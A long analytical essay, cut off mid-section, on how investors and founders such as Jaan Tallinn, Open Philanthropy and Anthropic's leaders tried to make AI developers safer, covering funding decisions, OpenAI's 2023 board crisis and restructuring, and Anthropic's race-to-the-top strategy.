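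OpenAI's founders also planned safeguards. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board, initially made up of himself and Musk, that would act as a "second key", according to The Verge. A month later he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had thus both sought a board with power over dangerous technology, within two years of each other.

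They soon fell out over who would hold that power. Musk feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". By 2017 OpenAI's executives worried that Musk himself "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's claims, accepting the jury's finding that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

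OpenAI's founding probably accelerated the field a good deal. Its researchers developed the large language models behind ChatGPT, and some of them left to start Anthropic. In April 2026 Tallinn told Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that OpenAI's founding also spoiled Hassabis's plan to use up DeepMind's lead. Once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, existed, no company could get far enough ahead to do this, because people and ideas move between companies and keep them close together.

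Tallinn caused little of this. He held about 1% of DeepMind, other buyers wanted the company, and Musk and Altman might have feared Google's AI work even if Google had never bought DeepMind. Thiel made a much larger difference to whether DeepMind got started, because he supplied most of its first money when hardly anyone else would.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI as well. Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn, reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met its staff regularly, but never put money into it. He met Dario Amodei this way, who later left with several colleagues, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn contacted Amodei at once, and in May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

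Tallinn had doubts at the time. He told Semafor that he welcomed a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He also turned down a seat on the board, which left him free to criticise the company from outside. He told Hsu that taking the seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's research institute, who joined the board.

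Whether his money displaced other money depends on what would have happened if he had not invested. The figures in this table are only examples, apart from the $124 million.

| If the investor stays out | What investing adds |
|---|---|
| Someone else supplies the same sum on the same day | No extra money, only a different shareholder |
| Someone else supplies it three months later | Up to three months of speed |
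| The company raises $80 million instead of $124 million | $44 million |
| The company raises the same sum, but fewer good researchers apply | Credibility, and the work of the extra recruits |

Even in the first case, the field as a whole may end up with more money, because a venture capital fund that misses its chance to invest in one AI company may invest in another.

Tallinn has debated the Anthropic investment in writing with a critic. The critic argued that the company would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in the first round, and that it would have lost much of its support if the wider community of people worried about AI had also refused to help. The critic admitted that the community would have alienated the founders and lost its influence over them by refusing, but thought it better to coordinate against launching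 another AI developer.

Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought that without him, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies founded by people from OpenAI, and perhaps at a higher valuation. In his view, Amodei and the other founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to strongly influence their early strategy. He acknowledged that the names of safety-minded investors might have helped with recruiting, though he wasn't sure.

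The critic then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, which seems right. Google alone had invested $300 million by April 2023. Amazon began investing that year and put in about $8 billion, according to Fortune (2026), some 65 times the entire first round. Investors had more reason to be eager after ChatGPT than in 2021, so these sums don't prove that the first round was easy to replace, but they make a long delay unlikely.

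The harder question is credibility. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn admitted that the same worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky before investing. It still wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

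He conceded that, although one investor can truthfully say that somebody else would have paid, if everyone who worries about AI invests for that reason, together they supply money, reputation and recruits that would be much harder to replace. This matters most for recruits, because in 2021 many of the researchers Anthropic wanted to hire belonged to the same community as its investors.

The displacement argument also weakens the case for investing to gain influence. An investor whom the founders can replace in a week adds little speed but can't demand much either. One they want for his reputation can bargain, but he may also speed the company up by giving it something it couldn't easily get from anyone else. By Tallinn's account, Anthropic's founders preferred his money to a venture capitalist's, which puts him somewhere between these two cases. He could have asked for conditions in 2021,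 ideally before he invested.

His influence has since declined. He told Hsu that as Anthropic's board grew, each stakeholder had less say, and that events now move too fast for someone who doesn't live nearby. Hsu mentioned an AI model's estimate that Tallinn's stake was worth about $10 billion, but warned that it could be totally wrong, and Tallinn did not confirm it. If it were right, he would have held between 2% and 3% of the company at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Amazon's much larger holding consisted of convertible notes and non-voting shares, so even an investment of billions of dollars doesn't necessarily come with a vote. But a company that needs to raise billions more next year has good reason to listen to investors who can provide the money.

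### Tallinn's verdict

In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest experiments for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI companies he had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that the companies were privately concerned but publicly reluctant to do anything about it. He still thought Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, and noted that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety problems. But he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

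Getting a company to pause is a demanding test of an investor's influence, because the company would have to give up its main business for half a year while its rivals carry on. Tallinn's investment might have had smaller effects, such as leading Anthropic to test its models longer or hire more safety researchers, but no public evidence shows that it did. When Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026, Tallinn called it the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't restrain themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part, Tallinn said that he hadn't directly, and that he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

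Tallinn's remaining reason to invest is the profit. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most. He told Hsu that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on building AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe. If he is anywhere near right, a dollar withheld from safety research is much harder to replace than a dollar withheld from a developer. One grant programme that he funds gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and about half of his giving went through other channels.

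The policy has its own risks. Tallinn acknowledges that some safety research has helped developers build more capable models, so he can be more confident that his grants have an effect than that the effect is good. People who depend on money from Anthropic shares may also hesitate to call for measures that would make those shares worthless, although Tallinn has not hesitated. In December 2026 he told the BBC that the process of training AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A week earlier, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (Forbes.kz, 2026) had described how the company made him a billionaire.

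Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Tallinn has said his policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because the money would still be locked up. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November 2026, more than five years after he invested.

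## A grant for a board seat: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board in 2021. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, in annual payments of $10 million starting that March. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation made the grant mainly for the influence it expected to gain from having a seat on OpenAI's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined the board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

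OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, and the foundation could not profit from OpenAI's success as Tallinn could from Anthropic's. The grant was also "general support", which a recipient can spend as it likes, and most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to make AI more capable. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed this broader partnership in reply. The foundation thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it gave the partnership as its main reason for the grant.

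### How Open Philanthropy chose

The foundation was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top research talent. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Relying largely on its technical advisers' views, the foundation concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It thought a third company, Vicarious, might qualify, but Vicarious published too little for it to be confident.

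Open Philanthropy expected leading AI labs to be essential for safety work. It thought safety researchers would need to work alongside the people building the most capable systems, and that the subject would become more respectable if a famous lab took it seriously. It also expected the labs to help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

OpenAI was a more practical choice than DeepMind, whose owner, Google, did not need a foundation's money. OpenAI was also in the same city as Open Philanthropy, which described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with the foundation. The two organizations had disagreed at first, because OpenAI stressed distributing AI as broadly as possible, while the foundation thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. OpenAI had since said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and the foundation no longer knew of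 any clear disagreement.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for more alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), for close study of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. The last request is surprising from a safety advocate, since basic research can also make AI more capable.

The foundation said it made the grant so much larger than its others in the field because, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group working only on risk. It also distrusted its own predictions beyond ten years, so it preferred a role inside an important organisation to funding any single line of research.

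Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the foundation unusually good information about OpenAI, but some of the advisers it relied on to identify the leading developers worked for one of them.

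The foundation said it would judge the result by whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or had changed the foundation's own thinking. It would also consider whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and how far the foundation agreed with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues of AI risk.

### What critics said in 2017

Some admirers of the deal thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post by Ben Hoffman (2017), argued that the low price was a sign that the foundation was giving up more than money. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was the foundation's public backing for OpenAI as a safety venture.

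A commenter replied that OpenAI had famous founders, full funding and all the recruits it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Hoffman worried more about people who would take up the subject a year later. They would see that Open Philanthropy, which many effective altruists treated as the default place to give, counted OpenAI among its safety grants. Seeing also that the safety groups Open Philanthropy funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, they would conclude that everyone agreed.

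Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have the money pledged to it, so $30 million might be a large share of what it could spend. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that, in his view, made AI more dangerous. He saw harm either way, since even a relatively small grant would endorse OpenAI, and a large one would help it grow. The foundation argued that a director could change OpenAI enough to make up for such harms, and Hoffman's argument doesn't address that claim.

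People who defend the grant have since described a more relaxed negotiation. Young organisations often give board seats to large funders, and by this account Altman would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy join but would not have minded if it had declined. If so, Karnofsky might have got the seat for less, in which case part of the $30 million bought no influence.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman also objected to OpenAI itself, arguing, as Tallinn later did, that a credible competitor would take away the lead DeepMind could have used to work on safety. Hoffman added that OpenAI would help less careful groups catch up by publishing its results. Commenters replied that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed. One thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol,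 which alarmed governments across Asia. Hoffman's worry has looked better founded since ChatGPT. But OpenAI had existed for more than a year by the time of the grant, so Open Philanthropy is responsible only for whatever its money and name added.

His remaining objection was that OpenAI would divert support from groups that worked only on safety. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four such groups combined, and about 60 times what it had given Yudkowsky's research institute. OpenAI would also take up Karnofsky's time and, though it was developing more capable AI, would dominate the field's public image for newcomers who wanted to work on safety.

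The loss of money is the least convincing part of this argument. The foundation had doubts about the institute's research, and it could have given the institute more money without taking any from OpenAI. The loss of time and talent is more plausible. But one commenter also expected a benefit, because people who ignored a small institute might listen to the same ideas from a lab that did excellent technical work.

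### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Defenders of the grant say it made little difference to OpenAI's progress. They think that without it, the founders would have turned to investors sooner or the original donors would have given more.

According to one widely repeated figure, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* give a total of $28.7 million. With either total, $10 million was about a third of the year's spending.

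| Year | Contributions received | Spending | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | No grant yet |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | Not comparable, as most staff had moved to a new company |

By the end of 2019 donors had given only about $130 million of the announced $1 billion, so the full grant was 23% of the money received, not just 3% of the money announced. By OpenAI's own figures, it was also as much as a third of the money from donors other than Musk. Even firm pledges could be paid late. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a note to its 2018 tax filing, one donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018. The donor's name is not public, though the sum equals two years of Open Philanthropy's grant.

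The money mattered to OpenAI, so Hoffman and the admirers he was answering were both wrong about it. If the foundation had stayed out and nobody had replaced its first $20 million, OpenAI would have lost enough to fund a little under five months of spending at its 2018 rate. Its net assets at the end of 2018 were $2.2 million, too little to cover the loss.

Other donors might not have filled the gap either. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and that December, according to OpenAI, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Investors were more likely to fill it. OpenAI's account of the talks shows that the founders had been discussing a for-profit arm since 2017. In November 2017, eight months after the grant, Greg Brockman wrote in his journal that they could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they were going to become a benefit corporation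 (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) within months. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called the entry the most damaging evidence against OpenAI at the 2026 trial.

The grant may have slowed OpenAI down by letting it rely on donations for longer, if a shortage of money would have sent the founders to investors in 2018 instead of 2019. But without the grant, OpenAI would have had less research to show those investors and might have raised less from them. The defenders are almost certainly right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but they have less reason to be sure that it would have moved at the same speed. A fair estimate is that the grant sped OpenAI up by somewhere between nothing and a few months.

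The endorsement may have mattered as much as the money. One defender of the grant estimates that effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, though most would have worked there without the grant. If the foundation's backing accounted for a tenth of that effect, it would have brought advanced AI forward by between two and a half weeks and three and a half months.

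### Karnofsky's years on the board

OpenAI's filings list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. His defenders say he made room for safety and governance on the board's agenda and got the other leaders to spend time on them. They concede that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. In April 2017, a commenter on Hoffman's blog credited Karnofsky and safety-minded staff with making OpenAI less committed to openness. But Karnofsky had only just joined the board, and OpenAI had published its change of view on openness before the grant.

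The biggest decision of those years was to create a for-profit company in March 2019. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, explained its structure in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). The nonprofit controlled the company through an intermediate company. Early investors and staff also owned shares, but could earn no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times in Microsoft's case. Any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. The company warned investors that it might never make a profit and said they should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Most directors could hold no shares in the company, and the board could still dismiss the chief executive.

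These are the kinds of protection a director in charge of governance would want, and Karnofsky was one of two directors with that job. No public record shows which protections he proposed, or whether the founders would have adopted them without him. The founders had their own reasons to adopt them, since they had raised money by promising that OpenAI would serve the public.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant thoroughly after three years to decide whether to renew it. It does not seem to have published a review, if it carried one out. It can't have kept giving the nonprofit $10 million a year, because the nonprofit's contributions from all donors fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021.

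Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Helen Toner, a researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, so it still included safety-minded people, but the foundation's own head was no longer a member. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after Karnofsky left.

### The board removes Altman and takes him back

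OpenAI's board had nine members in 2022. Three left in 2023 before the crisis and nobody replaced them, so by November the board had six members and a majority took four votes instead of five.

On 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, citing a lack of candour. The four were Toner, the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had spent months gathering evidence before the vote, The Next Web reported. Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Candour matters for safety because part-time directors learn much of what they know about a company from its chief executive, and if they can't trust that information, they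 can't tell whether a model is ready for release.

Brockman resigned the same day. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to take them. The board appointed two interim chief executives within three days. The 2023 tax filing lists total pay of $3,720 for the second, Emmett Shear. Altman was back by 22 November. OPB reported that Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Sutskever also left the board, so D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had voted against Altman to remain.

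### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. But this power only let them choose who held the job. They could not order OpenAI's researchers to stay, Microsoft to keep supplying computers, or investors to put in more money, and the company depended on all three.

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Chan Loui points out that the nonprofit's employees had moved into the for-profit company and now had a stake in its success, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. Many may also have admired Altman, or distrusted directors who gave them no examples of what he had done wrong.

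Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). Its job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable, because they could expect to continue the same work for the same leader, on computers Microsoft already owned.

If the directors had held out, they might have been left with a company with hardly any researchers while its former staff rebuilt the technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had a say. For anyone who cared about safety, that would probably have been worse than having Altman back at OpenAI. The board's threat to stand firm was therefore weak, and everyone involved in the negotiations could see that.

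The nonprofit was also small. In 2023 it spent $2.9 million, did not pay its outside directors, and ended the year with net assets of $21 million, about one six-hundredth of Microsoft's commitment. Chan Loui says of the relationship that "the tail is wagging the dog".

The defeat may not have been inevitable. At first, traders on prediction markets saw a real chance that Altman would stay out. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves to the staff, chosen a lasting successor and spoken to Microsoft first, although any of these steps could have alerted Altman and given him time to organise. Some of the foundation's sympathisers think the worst mistake came earlier, when people who worried about safety did too little to keep and add seats on the board.

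A funder would have had to address the problem much earlier still. In 2017 all of OpenAI's income came from donors, and one of them could have asked for lasting conditions, such as a limit on how much staff could own or money set aside for independent advice to the board. Open Philanthropy's published account of the grant includes no such condition. Once OpenAI could raise billions from investors, past donors had little leverage.

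### The later restructuring

The crisis gave investors a reason to want to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. At the end of 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares. Wiblin doubted that any sum could make up for this, because few grants could affect the development of advanced AI as much as running a leading developer. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit would be giving up a lot, but thought it might do best to bargain for as much as it could, because it had little practical control left.

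In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had changed its structure over time to pursue its mission against for-profit rivals. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block its proposed restructuring because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and where it is registered. OpenAI dropped its original proposal and negotiated a revised one with them. In October 2025, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that it had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

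Unlike Karnofsky and Toner, the attorneys general could withhold an approval that OpenAI needed and could not get from anyone else, and staff could not escape their authority by threatening to resign.

The nonprofit may have less control in practice than it does on paper. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026), all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board in January 2026, so the company is mostly directed by the same people who are supposed to supervise it. The nonprofit is now rich, with holdings in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Its grants that year totaled about $41 million, or 0.025% of those holdings. But its wealth depends on the company's share price, which could fall sharply if there were a second attempt to remove the company's chief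 executive.

Because Musk sued too late, his case did not settle whether these changes were lawful. That depended on whether the founders' promises had created a charitable trust and whether the restructuring had violated it (Fortune, 2026).

### The foundation's own three questions

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and it plainly is. The foundation's criteria identified the organisations that would matter, which many people with longer lists failed to do. Almost a decade later, OpenAI and DeepMind are still two of the three leaders, and Amodei, who was already advising the foundation, went on to lead the third. Vicarious, another candidate, turned to robotics and dropped out of contention.

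The foundation also asked whether the partnership had made a concrete difference at OpenAI or changed the foundation's own thinking. No public evidence ties a particular OpenAI decision before 2021 to Karnofsky. The board's clearest use of its power came two years after he left, in a vote that Toner helped carry but that was reversed within five days. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research in 2023, some supporters credited the grant, but nobody has shown a connection. As for the foundation's thinking, Karnofsky later said in an interview that he counted the grant neither among its better ones nor its worse ones. He considered it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and thought it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

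The last question was how well Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It had judged the leaders by their stated values, at a time when OpenAI had no investors and little to lose by being careful. In November 2023 a former Open Philanthropy employee voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive because the board could not rely on what he told it.

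## Building a leading developer to change the others: Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI almost three years before its board dismissed Altman, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They set out to run a developer themselves and change the others by example, whereas Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had tried to change developers that other people ran.

An investor or donor may speed a company up unintentionally, but acceleration is part of Anthropic's plan, because other developers pay attention to a competitor only if its models are good. The case for the company therefore depends on whether its rivals have changed enough to make up for that acceleration.

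### How the race to the top works

Anthropic calls its strategy the race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains it mainly through hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies now have a reason to copy the practice, because they lost someone they wanted. Amodei says that "almost without fail" a few such messages make them much more interested in it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

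He also expects Anthropic to influence the industry more directly. Other companies can use the safety methods it publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. The aim of the race to the top is to make the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He stresses that it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

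Pressure through hiring is plausible because few people can do this work, and a company may find a lost researcher harder to replace than a lost customer. It should work best for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to job candidates, such as publishing a safety policy. Amodei refers to the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check the claim against a particular case.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the race-to-the-top theory. A company in the lead pushes the others harder to improve, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

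The footnote makes leading a question of degree. Suppose, using invented figures, that copying by rivals removes 0.3 percentage points of risk if Anthropic is first and 0.2 points if it is a close second. Being first brings dangerous capabilities forward by two months, being second brings them forward by half a month, and each month adds 0.1 points of risk. The net reduction is then 0.1 points for first place and 0.15 for second, so Anthropic should aim to be second. If copying removed only 0.1 points when Anthropic was second, the net reduction there would fall to 0.05 points, and Anthropic should aim to be first. Nobody has measured how quickly influence falls with rank.

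### From reluctance to first place

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, quit in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh gives no dates for these stages. The account of the early years must be second-hand, because Zarkesh joined more than three years after the company was founded.

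Documents support a milder version of the first stage. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and kept it from the public. In a March 2023 strategy statement, the company said it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. This shows that Anthropic was reluctant to release a model that was ahead of everyone else's, but it had already done the research needed to build one.

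The evidence for the second stage is mostly people's memories of conversations. In 2023 one reader of the statement recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, so that its safety research stayed relevant, but not at the front. By contrast, someone who later joined the company remembered it being quite clear before then that Anthropic might advance the state of the art. Critics also point to a 2023 investor pitch about companies getting "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If employees were telling worried researchers one thing while the company told investors another, some of Anthropic's early support rested on a misunderstanding that the company had a duty to correct.

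Anthropic had moved to the front by March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and published scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly. A few weeks earlier, after the White House accord on superintelligence, Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a stronger claim than the one in Amodei's footnote.

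Anthropic may have learned from experience that rivals ignore a company in fourth place. But each change in its stance also suited its business, so the direction of the changes can't show whether experience or commercial pressure caused them.

### What rivals and lawmakers copied

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. In a review of the policy's results, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In an outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say that many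 of them used Anthropic's as a model.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have since also required frontier developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore helped to develop the first version of what is now a legal duty, including for companies with no interest in following its example.

Most large developers would probably have produced some kind of safety policy by the end of 2024 even without Anthropic. The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies for its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic can take more credit for the form of these policies, especially the idea of deciding in advance which capability calls for which safeguard, and perhaps for getting them published some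 months sooner.

Frameworks reduce risk only if companies act on them. Anthropic says it built better classifiers because of its own policy. These programs scan users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers, which is stronger evidence of action than a published framework because classifiers cost money to run and annoy legitimate customers.

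Amodei says that Anthropic also argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. In October 2026, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It would have overridden parts of state law, which made Anthropic's record look less consistent. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that Congress should override state law only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the draft so that states kept an important role.

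Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that this was not a very strong standard. Under the draft, the US Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, thought the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also noted that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Cimino wanted to give courts a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this, because it was in court with the Pentagon at the time.

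### Decisions that cost Anthropic something

Copying a framework requires little sacrifice. Anthropic has given up money or time for safety at least three times, which is better evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei says Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them. He also says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that rivals sometimes cite the strictness to sell their own models. The rivals' sales pitch counts against the race to the top, because it means some customers reward companies that don't copy Anthropic's safeguards.

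Anthropic gave up more by delaying the Mythos models. It first had models of this class in February 2026, but until June it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, because the models were good at finding ways to break into software. It released them generally once it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

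The delay gave defenders time to fix software before attackers had the same tool. That time was limited. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay development, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can lead to a firm losing government work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to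 rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

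Anthropic kept its position after the government made that expensive, which is good evidence that it means what it says about those two uses. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can influence other developers. The race to the top depends on rivals expecting to benefit from copying Anthropic, and a rival that watches it lose government business learns that taking the same stance could be expensive. The dispute also concerned how customers use AI, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building more capable models.

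### What Anthropic sped up

Anthropic's flagship now ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, so Anthropic is directly responsible for some of the field's progress. If it had never existed and everyone else had behaved exactly as they did, the best model at any moment would be OpenAI's or Google's, and the frontier would be behind where it is now by whatever lead Anthropic has. That lead is often a matter of weeks in public rankings, though by Amodei's own estimate it was several months in February 2026.

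The estimate leaves out how rivals responded. Zarkesh, a former insider, believes that Anthropic "significantly accelerated the AI race", in part by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh gives no figures, but a company that sees a competitor's models do much of the competitor's research will want its own models to do the same.

A further competitor can also raise the danger by shortening everyone's lead, and in Gan's model a third developer makes a catastrophe much more likely. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, there might have been one fewer leading company, more safety-minded people at OpenAI, and more time to spare. But Meta and SpaceXAI were trying to reach the frontier anyway, and the people who left OpenAI in 2021 did so partly because they did not trust it to be careful. The fair comparison is with a world in which they took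 other jobs or founded a different kind of company, and nobody can say how many leading developers that world would have.

Zarkesh adds that Anthropic accelerated China's AI development through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies under Chinese control, but this rule is hard to enforce against those that use false accounts or intermediaries. Without access to Claude, a developer could imitate OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic's net contribution is only the difference between learning from the best model and learning from the second best. That difference could be large for skills where Claude is far ahead, such as breaking into software in early 2026.

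### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its original scaling policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause, whatever its rivals did.

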